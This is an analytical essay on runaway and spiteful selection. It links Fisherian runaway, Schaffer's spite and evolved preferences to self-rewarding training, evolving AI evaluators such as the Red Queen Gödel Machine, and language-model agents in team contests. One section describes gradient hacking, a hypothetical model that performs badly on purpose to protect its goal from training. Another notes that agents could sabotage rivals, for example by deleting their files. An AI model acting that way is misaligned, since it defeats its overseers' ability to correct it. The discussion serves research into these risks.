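The feedback is easiest to see in the setup that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) describes, where the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% and another 40%, and each round of training multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1.5. After five rounds, the first answer has about 96%. If it had started at 40%, it would have ended at about 4%. The outcome depends on which answer the model favoured at the start, so training helps if the model's initial preferences were usually right. The outcome is arbitrary in the same sense as Lande's tails, but the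 process ends in certainty because a probability can't exceed 100%.

A small amount of outside information can sometimes prevent a collapse in accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations improved at first, but then its accuracy fell sharply while its reward kept rising. Including known answers in 10% or even just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The amount needed presumably depends on how strong the feedback is, so 1% may not be enough elsewhere.

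### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Developers may want judges to change because agents can outgrow a fixed judge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, first released in June 2026, that lets judges evolve but limits how far they can drift. Its name also refers to the Gödel Machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would be an improvement.

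The system keeps a branching archive of workspaces. Each workspace contains agents that do a task, evaluators that judge the results, and a "meta-agent" that edits the code of all of them, including its own. At each step, the system either makes an edited copy of a workspace or tests an existing one. It favours copying workspaces whose descendants have done well overall, since an edit that brings no immediate gain may make later gains possible.

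An evaluator can change only at certain checkpoints, so all the agents face the same standard between them. At each checkpoint, the system tests the current evaluator and its challengers on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. It ranks them by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the value that an evaluator's true accuracy has an estimated 95% chance of exceeding. An evaluator that is right on 9 out of 10 examples gets about 0.64, while one that is right on 85 out of 100 gets about 0.78. The system selects the evaluator with the highest estimate and keeps the current one if there is a tie.

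When a challenger wins, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. Otherwise agents would keep their rank because of judgements that the new evaluator might not make. In a comparison run that kept the old scores, new evaluators barely changed the rankings. Rescoring agents takes a lot of computation, so each checkpoint comes after about twice as many evaluations as the last.

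The results are promising but limited. The main comparison was with a similar search whose evaluators never changed.

| Task and measure | Fixed evaluators | Evolving evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programming: tasks passed | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Paper writing: average acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Proof writing: average mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The programming test had only 28 tasks, so the difference is two tasks, but it was scored by running the code instead of asking a judge. In paper writing, one of the four reviewers had evolved alongside the winning writers. Without that reviewer, the averages are about 26% and 44%, so the advantage remains. The best writer also used about five times as much computation during the search, although another writer from the same system reached 38.8% with roughly equal computation. No human experts rated the papers, so it is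 unclear whether they were better or only more appealing to AI reviewers.

Iacob and colleagues found that their evolved proof writer did no better than a hand-built system when they left out the grader that had evolved with it. The evolved writer scored 4.03, against 4.08 for the hand-built system, and produced fewer perfect proofs.

By the end of a separate set of runs with a fixed reviewer, that reviewer accepted all 75 papers used to test the writers, so it could no longer distinguish better writers from worse ones. It was 78% accurate on the human-judged papers, compared with 95% for the reviewer from the full system, though the second figure is uncertain by about 10 points.

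The Red Queen Gödel Machine has two of the ingredients of runaway selection. Its evaluators change, and they are linked to the agents they judge, because most of the edits it kept in the programming experiments altered code that both used. The known answers are a strong anchor, since an evaluator gains no advantage at a checkpoint if it merely comes to give high scores to whatever the current agents produce. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) write in *who evaluates the evaluator* that the system would have "no floor" without such an anchor.

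The system can also push evaluators in the opposite direction from a runaway. One fixed-search reviewer accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Each time they replaced a reviewer, Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-written papers it had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of AI papers and about 30% of human papers. It was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 88% for the best fixed-search reviewer. This reviewer learned to reject the kind of papers that had succeeded with its predecessor, as in an arms race, whereas in Fisher's process the standard follows the trait and rewards more of it.

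Iacob and colleagues warn that the evaluators may still drift despite this protection if the known answers are biased or too few. A good set of answers keeps the evaluators accurate but also limits them to distinctions that the examples already contain.

### Could a model run away with its own training?

Kidd's *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* (April 2022) compares the peacock's tail with *gradient hacking*, a hypothetical process in which a model with its own goal steers its training to protect that goal. Such a model might perform badly whenever training began to change the goal, so that the change looked like a mistake. Similarly, a shorter tail helps a peacock survive, but female preference masks this advantage because males with shorter tails get fewer mates.

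Kidd answers no to the title question, since no agent directs the growth of the tail. But Kidd thinks the comparison shows how a search in small steps can get stuck with a harmful trait, even if nothing plans it. Kidd advises making the outside pressure stronger than any that arises inside the model.

One commenter on *Is Fisherian Runaway Gradient Hacking?* objected that the feedback should be negative. Suppose the best trait value for survival is 0 and females currently prefer 0.5. A female who wants successful sons should choose a male somewhere below 0.5, to balance survival against attractiveness. If all females did this, the preference would shrink.

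This objection would be right if females could adjust their preferences to whatever was best for their descendants. In Lande's basic model they can't, because the preference changes only through its genetic link to the trait. The commenter also assumed that females have a favourite value of the trait, which makes a runaway much harder to start.

Kidd raises a more serious difficulty. Gradient descent trains a single model, but Lande's process needs a population of individuals that vary, so that selection can act on the differences. In ordinary training on a fixed set of correct answers, the model also can't influence what counts as correct. It might resist a change, but it can't make the standard change along with its traits.

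A single model that rewards itself produces many answers to each question, which supply the variation, and training reinforces the ones it rates highest. The same network does the rating, so training can change its preferences too. The lack of a population therefore doesn't rule out a runaway, but it could make one harder to notice. Biologists can compare the ornaments of isolated populations, but a developer with only one model has nothing to compare it with and would need an outside test.

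## When does selection reward harming rivals rather than doing well?

Selection rewards harming rivals when it ranks agents against each other and they can also affect each other's scores. An agent that gives up 4 points to reduce its rival's score by 8 then gains 4 points relative to that rival. If either condition is missing, selection rewards harming a rival only when doing so also raises the agent's own score.

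An agent's *absolute score* is what it earns. Its *relative score* is what it earns compared with the agents it competes with for selection.

### A firm that wins by losing money

Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product. Each chooses how many units to make, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total output of both firms.

| A's output | B's output | Profit per unit | A's profit | B's profit | A's lead |
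| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | −9 |

In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units. If B makes 4, A earns *q*(8 − *q*) by making *q* units, which is highest at *q* = 4. Each would earn more if both made 3, but then either could gain by making more.

If firm A raises its output from 4 to 6 while B stays at 4, A's profit falls from 16 to 12, but B's falls from 16 to 8. A process that keeps the higher earner and replaces the other with a copy of it will therefore select A. Both firms then produce 6 and earn nothing. If one of them cut its output to 3, it would earn 9, but its rival would earn 18 and be selected instead.

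A's lead is the difference between the two profits, which works out as

(12*a* − *a*²) − (12*b* − *b*²)

where *a* and *b* are the two outputs. A controls only the first bracket, which is largest at *a* = 6, so making 6 gives A its best relative score whatever B does.

The economist Mark Schaffer found that this conflict between absolute and relative success is general. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, asks what happens when one member of a finite population switches strategy. The original strategy is stable if the switcher never earns more than the agents who kept it. As Ania (2005), in *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations*, points out, a stable strategy therefore maximises

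(payoff to the agent that switches) − (payoff to each agent that does not)

A Nash equilibrium strategy maximises only the player's own payoff. Schaffer called the evolutionarily stable behaviour in finite populations "spiteful", and found that it becomes more so as the population shrinks.

In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989), Schaffer challenged Milton Friedman's conjecture that surviving firms are those that maximise profit. A firm with enough market power to affect its rivals may give up some profit and lower its own chance of survival. But if it lowers its rivals' chances more than its own, it is still more likely to survive than they are.

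When only two agents compete, ranking them removes any common interest. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) notes that every symmetric two-player game becomes zero-sum if each player's score is its own payoff minus the other's. The firms can both increase their profits by cutting output from 4 to 3, but they can't both gain a lead. Some games also become versions of rock-paper-scissors when scored this way, so no single move is stable.

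Ania shows that absolute and relative success favour the same strategy in games where the payoffs always add up to the same total, and in games where changing strategy always affects the agent that changes more than it affects the others. In the example of the two firms, the change affects the rival more. A firm that raises its output from 4 to 4.1 loses only 0.01, while its rival loses 0.4. A small move away from any smooth equilibrium of this kind barely lowers the agent's own payoff, because that payoff is already at a peak, so an agent can begin to harm a rival with little loss to itself.

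A player can also harm rivals by withholding a benefit. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (Chalub and Souza, 2025) discusses a game in which each player can put one unit into a pot, which an organiser multiplies and shares equally among all players. With four players and a multiplier of 6, each unit returns 1.5 to the player who put it in, so every player does better by contributing. If everyone contributes, each player gains 5. If one player keeps their unit, that player gains only 4.5 but still finishes ahead of the other three, who gain 3.5 each.

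### Hamilton's spite

In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton asked whether an animal would ever accept an injury to itself so that another suffered a greater one, which became the informal definition of *spite*. Under *Hamilton's rule*, natural selection favours a social behaviour when

−*C* + *RB* > 0

where *C* is the cost to the animal that acts, *B* is the benefit to the one it affects, and *R* is how closely the two are related. *B* is negative when the behaviour does harm. A harmful act that also costs the actor something can therefore spread only if *R* is negative too, which means that the victim shares fewer genes with the actor than an average member of the population does.

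In a small population, this is true of everyone else. Suppose that an animal is equally similar to all *N* − 1 others. The population average includes the animal itself, which shares all its own genes, so each of the others falls slightly below the average. Taking their similarity as zero for simplicity, the average is 1/*N* and

*R* = (0 − 1/*N*)/(1 − 1/*N*) = −1/(*N* − 1)

In a population of *N* animals, selection therefore favors harming rivals if the harm is more than *N* − 1 times the attacker's own loss. With two animals, the harm only has to exceed that loss, but with 101 it has to be more than 100 times as large.

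*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) argues that harming rivals is selfish when it leaves the actor with more surviving offspring. In a population of constant size, destroying a rival's offspring makes room for others, and the animal's own offspring fill part of it. An animal that holds more territory than it needs may have fewer young, but more of them may survive to adulthood. The paper reserves "spite" for harm that lowers the actor's number of surviving offspring. Such harm can evolve only if animals direct it at less related individuals, so that closer relatives benefit.

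The disagreement is partly about whether to measure a firm's loss or gain in profit or in copies. A firm that moves from 4 to 6 is spiteful if we count profit, because it gives up some profit to harm its rival, but selfish if we count copies, because the move makes it more likely to leave copies. In either case, the firm may have no *spiteful preference*, meaning it may not value the rival's loss for its own sake.

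### How the number of rivals changes the incentive

Now suppose that *N* firms play the same game in separate pairs, and that selection compares each firm's profit with the average of all the others. Everyone starts at 4 units and one firm raises its output by *d*. The profits become:

- the firm that changed: (4 + *d*)(4 − *d*) = 16 − *d*²
- its partner: 4(4 − *d*) = 16 − 4*d*
- each firm in another pair: 16

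The average of the others is 16 − 4*d*/(*N* − 1), because only one of them has lost anything. The firm beats this average if *d*² is less than 4*d*/(*N* − 1), or

*d* < 4/(*N* − 1)

Hamilton's rule gives the same condition, with a cost of *d*² and harm of 4*d*. The next table also shows the stable output, 12(*N* − 1)/(3*N* − 4), at which no firm can beat the average of the others by changing its own output alone.

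| Firms compared | Largest increase above 4 that still beats the average | Stable output | Profit of each firm at that output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 4.15 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.01 | 15.9 |

With 100 firms, selection leads to almost the same output as ordinary profit-seeking. Harming one rival out of 99 barely changes the average, but the firm still pays the full cost.

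Whether selection rewards harming a rival also depends on the exact selection rule. If only the highest earner left copies, a firm in a population of ten would gain nothing by harming its partner, because the eight firms in other pairs would still earn 16.

Chalub and Souza found a similar change in the Hawk-Dove game, with a resource worth 3 points and an injury that takes away 10. A Hawk never earns less than its opponent in a match, though two Hawks do badly against each other. A single Hawk among Doves was more likely to take over than a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage in populations of up to 13, but less likely in larger ones.

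### Competition within a large population

Whether selection rewards harming rivals depends on how many rivals it compares an agent with, and this number can be small even in a huge population. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) models a population in which a single contest can decide which of two animals replaces the other. The model subtracts a fraction *α* of the opponent's payoff from an animal's own. When *α* is 0, animals compete with the population as a whole, and when it is 1, only the difference between the two opponents' payoffs counts.

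In the earlier Hawk-Dove example, where the resource was worth 4 and an injury cost 10, the population settled at 40% Hawks. If *α* is 0.2, the formula in Morgan and Steiglitz gives 60% Hawks, and the average payoff falls from 1.2 to 0.2. If *α* is about 0.43 or more, everyone becomes a Hawk and the average payoff is −3. These results hold for populations of any size. Morgan and Steiglitz expect *α* to be small in nature, however, because an animal's success usually depends on more than one contest.

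Biologists describe the *scale of competition* as local when animals compete for places with the same individuals they can harm, and global when they compete with the whole population. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004), by Andy Gardner and Stuart West, points out that earlier models in which spite evolved had often assumed local competition implicitly.

Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, tested the idea with two strains of bacteria. One strain made a toxin that killed the other but not its own kind, though making it slowed the strain's growth somewhat. The bacteria grew in sets of six tubes, which contained either one strain each or a mixture of both. To create local competition, the researchers took an equal share of the next generation from every tube. To create global competition, they mixed the tubes first,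 so tubes with more bacteria contributed more.

Over five rounds, toxin producers did better under local competition than under global competition, but whether the strains shared a tube mattered much more. Even in separate tubes, where the toxin had nothing to kill, the slower-growing producers died out under global competition but held steady under local competition. The experiment is therefore only modest evidence that local competition favours harm in particular.

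Harm can also spread if harmful agents mostly meet agents unlike themselves, a pattern known as *anti-correlated interaction*. Suppose that harming a partner lowers an agent's own fitness by 0.2 and the partner's by 0.8. In a large population that mixes at random, everyone is equally likely to meet a harmful agent, but only harmful agents lose the 0.2, so they die out. Now suppose that a share *r* of meetings are always between different types and the rest stay random. Harmful agents then suffer less harm than harmless ones, and they spread if *r* is greater than 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

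In simulations of 50 agents that could choose whom to visit, harmful and harmless agents both learned to visit harmless ones, so harmful agents rarely met each other. When agents copied those with a higher average payoff per meeting, harmful behaviour could take over the population, provided the harm was large enough compared with the payoff that harmful agents gave up to inflict it. Harmful behaviour died out when agents instead copied those with a higher total payoff, because harmful agents received fewer visits, which reduced their totals but not their averages.

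### Firms that copy the most profitable firm

Firms can drive each other's profits to zero without any of them going bankrupt. In 1997 the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo modeled firms that copy the output of whichever firm earned the most in the previous period, and occasionally try an output at random. If all the firms have the same costs, they end up producing so much that the price equals the cost of making another unit.

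In the two-firm game, suppose that both firms make 4 units and one happens to try 6. It earns 12 and its rival earns 8, so the rival copies it and both earn nothing. If one of them then tries 3, its profit rises from 0 to 9. But it sees that its rival earned 18 by making 6, so it goes back to making 6 and both earn nothing again.

Adding more firms to the same market, unlike adding separate pairs, doesn't remove this effect, because extra output now hurts every rival at once. All the firms earn the same profit per unit, so as long as that profit is positive, the firm that produces the most earns the most. With ten firms in the market above, each would earn about 1.2 at the Nash equilibrium, and imitation would still reduce that profit to zero. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2004) extends the result to other games, including some where players draw on a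 common resource.

*Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2007) showed that the theory depends on the firms having identical costs. If one firm has slightly lower fixed costs, it can change its output a little and still earn the most, so the others copy changes in either direction. Over time, the firms may all settle on any output.

People were less sensitive to cost differences than the theory predicts. Apesteguia and colleagues had 45 students play in groups of three for 60 rounds. The students didn't know how their choices determined their profits, but after each round they saw what the others had chosen and earned. The Nash equilibrium was 30 units each, and profits reached zero at 40. Students produced 34.1 units on average when costs were equal and 34.7 when one player had a cost advantage. Profits were about 40% below the equilibrium level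 in both cases.

Longer experience can reverse the result. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran a similar experiment for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Play became very competitive within the first 50 rounds, as in earlier experiments. Output then fell, often reaching the Nash level after about 100 rounds, and kept falling. Pairs ended close to the output that would maximise their joint profit, and groups of three moved much of the way towards it.

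The players seem to have stopped copying the highest earner. Instead, they matched each other's output and reversed changes that had reduced their own profits. As a result, when one player raised or cut output, the others soon did the same.

These players could learn from their own profits, which gave them a reason to abandon imitation. Selection that kept only the higher earner in each pair would work against this learning. If two firms had each learned to make 3 units and one then raised its output to 6, it would earn 18 and its partner would earn 9.

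### Ranking without contact

Selection can reward harming rivals only if agents can affect their rivals' scores. Suppose each of our firms had its own market, where the only other seller was a machine that always made 4 units. Each firm would earn *q*(8 − *q*), whatever the other firm did. Even if only the higher earner survived, each firm's best choice would be to make 4 units, since it could get ahead only by raising its own earnings.

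In some training methods for language models, a model makes several separate attempts at the same problem, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. A high score for one attempt raises that average and so lowers the others' relative scores. But an attempt that can't affect the others can improve its relative score only by improving its absolute score. If the attempts ran on a shared computer, one could also gain by harming another, for example by deleting its files.

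The reward for harming rivals also depends on the ranking. If an engineer kept every firm that earned at least 14, a firm that moved from 4 to 6 would fail along with its rival. Without a ranking, agents may still harm each other for direct gain, as a thief does, but selection doesn't reward them for the victim's loss.

### Changing the selection rule for language-model agents

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, compared selection rules using language-model agents. This is a different Kumar from the one behind Digital Red Queen. Two teams of three agents, Blue and Red, each followed a written list of rules called a constitution. A language model rewrote the constitutions over 30 generations, while the agents' underlying model stayed the same. Selection favoured the versions that did better against the other team's current rules.

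The experiments used three definitions of fitness. Under separate scoring, a team's fitness was its own score. Under score difference, it was its own score minus the other team's. The third applied only to Red and set its fitness to 1 minus Blue's score, ignoring Red's own score.

In the first setting, agents moved around a grid, gathered materials for their team's buildings, and could attack or steal from others. A team's score depended on its building progress and survival, with a penalty for attacking its own members. Red's starting rules included an instruction to sabotage its opponents.

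Under separate scoring, with Blue's rules fixed, Red turned to gathering materials for its own buildings. The correlation between the two teams' scores was +0.088 across the 30 generations. One run of that length can't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction, but Blue's score stayed between 0.65 and 0.73, so Red did Blue little harm. Separate scoring may not always lead to productive building, since in pilot runs both teams' scores collapsed towards zero within 15 generations.

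Under score difference, again with Blue fixed, the results looked more like the two-firm game. The paper gives detailed scores for seven generations:

| | Separate scoring | Score difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue's score | 0.65 to 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.73 |
| Red's score | mostly 0.49 to 0.60 | 0.21 to 0.46 |

Red did worse when it evolved under score difference, and it sometimes lowered Blue's score too. It never overtook Blue and trailed by an average of 0.27. When both teams evolved under this rule, they traded the lead and were almost level on average, but Blue's reported scores ranged from below zero to only 0.34.

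Red didn't reliably get better at harming Blue, even when only harm counted. After five generations under the third rule, it had cut Blue's score to 0.13, but by generation 30 Blue was back at 0.49 and Red's constitution had grown longer. Kumar, Singh and colleagues think that the language model kept reintroducing productive rules, and that the fitness estimates were too noisy for selection to remove them. When each estimate came from five simulated games instead of two, Red kept Blue's score between about 0.13 and 0.40 for the whole run.

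The second setting was a public goods game. Six agents could contribute money to a pool, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. They could also pay to punish others. Blue started with rules for contributing generously and Red with rules for free-riding. Under separate scoring, Blue rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and Red from 0.177 to 0.782, and both stayed near 0.78 for the last ten generations. Results were similar with three other multipliers.

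This result fits better with both teams learning to cooperate than with an arms race, which is how Kumar, Singh and colleagues describe it because the shared pool ties the teams' results together. Each unit contributed added 1.5 to what the teams shared, so they weren't competing for a fixed amount, and neither team's fitness fell when the other did well. The result shows that agents can affect each other's scores without selection rewarding harm.

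The main results each come from a single run with two simulated games per evaluation, so we don't know how much they would vary across runs. The public goods result is somewhat firmer because it covers four multipliers. On the grid, separate scoring and score difference led to different results, as the theory predicts, but more runs are needed to confirm this.

### Tournaments that don't reward harm

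Organisers can often keep a ranking and still remove the reward for harming rivals. Caspar Oesterheld's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers tournaments like Axelrod's, where people submit programs that all play each other. Suppose a program can sometimes secretly lower its opponent's score by 100 points without affecting its own. A program designed only to maximise its own score has no reason to do this, but one designed to rank highly does, and would even give up a few of its own points to do it.

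One solution is to pay entrants for every point they earn, whatever their rank, but Oesterheld thinks this is impractical, partly because it would pay people just for entering. The alternative is to divide the entrants at random into two groups, A and B. Programs in group A play only against those in group B, and the organisers rank each group separately, so a program never competes for rank with one it plays.

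If our firms entered such a tournament, a firm in group A that made 6 units instead of 4 would earn 12 per match and reduce each group B opponent's earnings by 8. Its rivals in group A would still earn 16, so it would fall behind them. This assumes that the matches are independent. If programs remembered earlier matches, one in group A might cause its opponents to play more aggressively against the rest of group A.

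The split also makes the results less precise, because with 40 entrants in two equal groups, each program meets 20 opponents instead of 39. The incentive can return if outsiders combine the two rankings, or run all the published programs against each other and announce a single winner. Organisers could publish only the rankings, but then no one could tell how close the runner-up came to winning.

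Oesterheld suggests that the incentive to do harm is probably weak in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, because programs have few ways to hurt each other without losing many points themselves. The incentive also tends to weaken as the number of entrants grows. But if only two programs have a realistic chance of coming first and they can recognise each other, their match is effectively zero-sum, however many others take part.

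## When does selection favour competitive preferences?

Selection can favour a competitive preference when other agents can see it and respond by giving way, even if an agent's fitness depends only on its own payoff. When others can't see the preference, it usually lowers the agent's payoff and dies out, unless selection ranks agents against the rivals they can harm.

### Inheriting preferences instead of actions

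In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed what became known as the *indirect evolutionary approach* to this question. Agents inherit preferences and choose the actions that best satisfy them, given what they expect others to do. The resulting *material payoffs*, such as food or profit, determine how many copies each agent leaves. Among learning agents, the inherited preference could be an evolved reward function, and the inner loop would find the actions that satisfy it.

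Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, conclude from a survey of the field that selection favours agents that care solely about their own material payoff only if preferences are hidden and the population is large and well mixed.

### A firm that wants its rival to lose

In the two-firm game, the profit on each unit is 12 minus total output, and two profit-seeking firms make 4 units each and earn 16. Now suppose that firm A tries to maximise its own profit minus *k* times firm B's profit:

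*a*(12 − *a* − *b*) − *kb*(12 − *a* − *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the two outputs. If *k* is 0, A cares only about its own profit, and if *k* is 1, it cares only about its lead. A's best output is where the slope with respect to *a* is zero:

12 − 2*a* − *b* + *kb* = 0, so *a* = 6 − (1 − *k*)*b*/2

B cares only about its own profit, so its best output is *b* = 6 − *a*/2. If B can see A's preference, it can work out what A will do, and the two equations together give

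*a* = 12(1 + *k*)/(3 + *k*)

*b* = 12/(3 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, A makes 6 units and earns 18, while B makes 3 units and earns 9. A would have earned only 16 if it had tried to maximise profit.

A profit-seeking firm couldn't get the same result by announcing that it would make 6. Once B had cut its output to 3, A would do better to make 4.5, and B knows this. But a firm with *k* = 1 prefers to make 6 whatever B does, so B has to adjust. The preference works as a commitment, an idea that the economist Thomas Schelling made famous in 1960.

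If B can't see A's preference, it keeps making 4, and A earns only 12. A still earns more than B, but that helps it only if selection compares the two firms, as in Schaffer's analysis. If selection depends on profit alone, A would have done better without the preference.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, explain why even a slight bias can benefit a player if others see it. Suppose A's preference leads it to make 4.1 units instead of 4. If B doesn't react, this lowers A's payoff by only 0.01. But B responds by making 3.95, which raises A's payoff by about 0.2. Heifetz and colleagues report that, in almost every game and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of visible bias benefits the player.

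### When both firms' preferences evolve

If competitive firms earn more, they will become common and start to meet each other. Let B's weight on A's profit be *m*. Solving the two firms' equations again gives

*a* = 12(1 + *k*)/*D*

*b* = 12(1 + *m*)/*D*

where *D* = 4 − (1 − *k*)(1 − *m*). The profit on each unit is 12(1 − *km*)/*D*, so A earns

144(1 + *k*)(1 − *km*)/*D*²

The table shows A's profit when each firm can see the other's weight.

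| A's weight | B's weight is 0 | B's weight is 1/3 | B's weight is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 12.96 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 17.28 | 13.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 0 |

A weight of 1 works best against a firm that cares only about profit, but two firms with that weight earn nothing. The best response to a firm with a weight of 1 is to care only about profit.

A stable weight has to be the best reply to itself. To find it, take the logarithm of A's profit, set its slope with respect to *k* to zero, and then set *m* = *k*:

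1/(1 + *k*) − *k*/(1 − *k*²) − 2(1 − *k*)/[(1 + *k*)(3 − *k*)] = 0

This simplifies to 1 − 3*k* = 0, so *k* = 1/3. Each firm then makes 4.5 units and earns 13.5. Slightly more competitive newcomers earn more than the residents if the population starts at a weight below 1/3, and slightly less competitive newcomers do if it starts between 1/3 and 1. Small changes therefore move the population's weight to 1/3 from either side.

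Selection in this example acts only on absolute profit, yet it produces firms that value their rivals' losses as ends in themselves. These firms all earn less than they would if they all cared only about their own profit.

### Games that favour concern for others

The competitive firm gains because its rival responds to its higher output by producing less. Economists call actions *strategic substitutes* when an increase in one player's action makes the other want to do less, and *strategic complements* when it makes the other want to do more.

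In 1998 Güth and Helmut Bester studied a game in which a player with effort *x*, whose partner puts in effort *y*, earns

*x*(12 + *κy* − *x*)

(They allowed other values in place of 12.) The number *κ* measures how much the partner's effort helps. Bester and Güth found that when *κ* is positive, selection favours players who visibly care about their partner's payoff. Alex Possajennikov later extended the analysis to spite. The stable weight on the partner's payoff is *κ*/(2 − *κ*), where a negative weight means spite. In the two-firm game, *κ* is −1, so the weight is −1/3, as above. If *κ* is 1/2, the weight is +1/3.

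Heifetz and colleagues proved that populations reach this weight from any starting mix that includes every weight from −1 to 1. Their proof covers only values of *κ* between −0.4 and 0.5, so it doesn't apply to the two firms.

Suppose that *κ* is 1/2 and a player meets a partner who cares only about its own payoff. If both can see each other's preferences, the payoffs are:

| Player's weight on its partner's payoff | Player's payoff | Partner's payoff |
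| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| +1/3 (altruistic) | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| −1/3 (spiteful) | 62.9 | 61.2 |

The altruist works harder, and its partner responds by working harder too. The altruist earns less than its partner but more than the 64 that self-interested players earn from each other. Altruism therefore spreads in a large population, where most self-interested players play each other. The spiteful player earns more than its partner but less than 64, so spite dies out. In a population of only these two players, selection would favour spite instead.

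*The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences* (Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, 1997) compares players within the same game. Some care only about their own payoff, while others, the competitive players, also care about how it compares with the average. In a symmetric two-player game with strategic complements, the competitive player earns more than its opponent unless both choose the same action.

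With strategic substitutes, the result also requires that each player's action consistently helps or consistently harms the other, and that the ordinary game has no equilibrium in which the players act differently. Output competition between firms meets these conditions under standard assumptions, but Hawk-Dove does not. In Hawk-Dove, a competitive player that expects its opponent to play Hawk may still play Dove, and then it earns less than its opponent.

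Koçkesen and colleagues apply their result to small populations in which everyone plays in a single game. In a large population whose members meet in pairs, a more competitive firm can earn more than its opponent and die out anyway. A firm with a weight of 1 earns 12 against a firm with a weight of 1/3, which earns 8, but two firms with a weight of 1/3 earn 13.5 each when they meet.

### Hidden and faked preferences

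In the models above, preferences differ only in one number. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) allows any preferences in two-player games with a limited set of actions. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, so agents behave as if they cared only about their own payoffs. If preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be *efficient*, meaning that no other strategy would earn both players more if they both used it.

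Visible preferences lead to efficiency because newcomers can treat each other differently from everyone else. Suppose everyone defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a few newcomers like mutual cooperation enough to cooperate with each other. They still defect against the residents, so they do as well as the residents in those meetings and better when they meet each other. Biologists and economists call this a *secret handshake*.

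The same idea could work against firms with a weight of 1/3. Newcomers would earn 13.5 by making 4.5 units against residents, and 18 by making 3 units against each other. The simpler models don't include this behaviour because a fixed weight on the rival's profit can't produce it. Whether visible preferences lead to competition or cooperation therefore depends partly on which preferences can arise.

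Preferences may also be visible only some of the time. In a similar model, where players could overestimate the benefits of their actions, Heifetz and colleagues found that the stable bias grew with the share of meetings in which players saw each other's biases. The bias disappeared only if players never saw each other's biases or if their actions didn't affect each other. Applying the same method to the two firms gives a stable weight of about 0.21 if preferences are visible in half the meetings and 0.06 if they are visible in a tenth.

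A profit-seeking firm could also pretend to be competitive. If it convinced B that it had a weight of 1, B would make only 3 units. The firm could then make 4.5 units and earn 20.25, more than the 18 that a truly competitive firm earns. If many firms did this, their rivals would stop believing the signal. Alger and Weibull note this problem, along with the common reply that some signs of emotion, such as blushing, are hard to fake.

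Firms can make a preference more credible by writing it into a manager's contract. In a model by Koçkesen and colleagues, an owner who cares only about profit chooses to pay the manager partly for doing well compared with the rival firm. The contract gives the firm an advantage only if the rival sees it, and a secret change to it would remove that advantage.

### Meeting one's own kind

Even when preferences are hidden, selection can favour ones that differ from self-interest if agents tend to meet others of their own type. Economists call this tendency *assortative matching*. It may arise because relatives live near each other or because people learn their values from the same teachers. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) measures it by *σ*, the difference between a resident's chance of meeting a resident and a rare newcomer's chance of meeting a resident. If newcomers meet their own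 kind a quarter of the time, *σ* is 0.25.

They show that selection favours agents who maximise

(1 − *σ*) × (payoff given what the partner does) + *σ* × (payoff if the partner did the same)

A firm's expected profit is (1 − *σ*)*a*(12 − *a* − *b*) + *σa*(12 − 2*a*). Setting its slope in *a* to zero, with *a* = *b*, gives an output of 12/(3 + *σ*). With random matching (*σ* = 0), each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If *σ* is 0.25, each produces about 3.7 and earns 17, and if *σ* is 1, each produces 3 and earns 18. Meeting one's own kind therefore favours restraint, because firms that overproduce often face others that do the same.

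In a small population, an agent is slightly less likely than others to meet its own type, because it can't meet itself. Substituting −1/(*N* − 1) for *σ* gives 12(*N* − 1)/(3*N* − 4), the stable output found earlier when selection compared *N* firms. Small populations and assortative matching thus have opposite effects on stable output.

Assortative matching can also offset the advantage of a visible competitive preference. If the firms can see each other's weights and newcomers meet their own kind half the time, the stable weight is zero.

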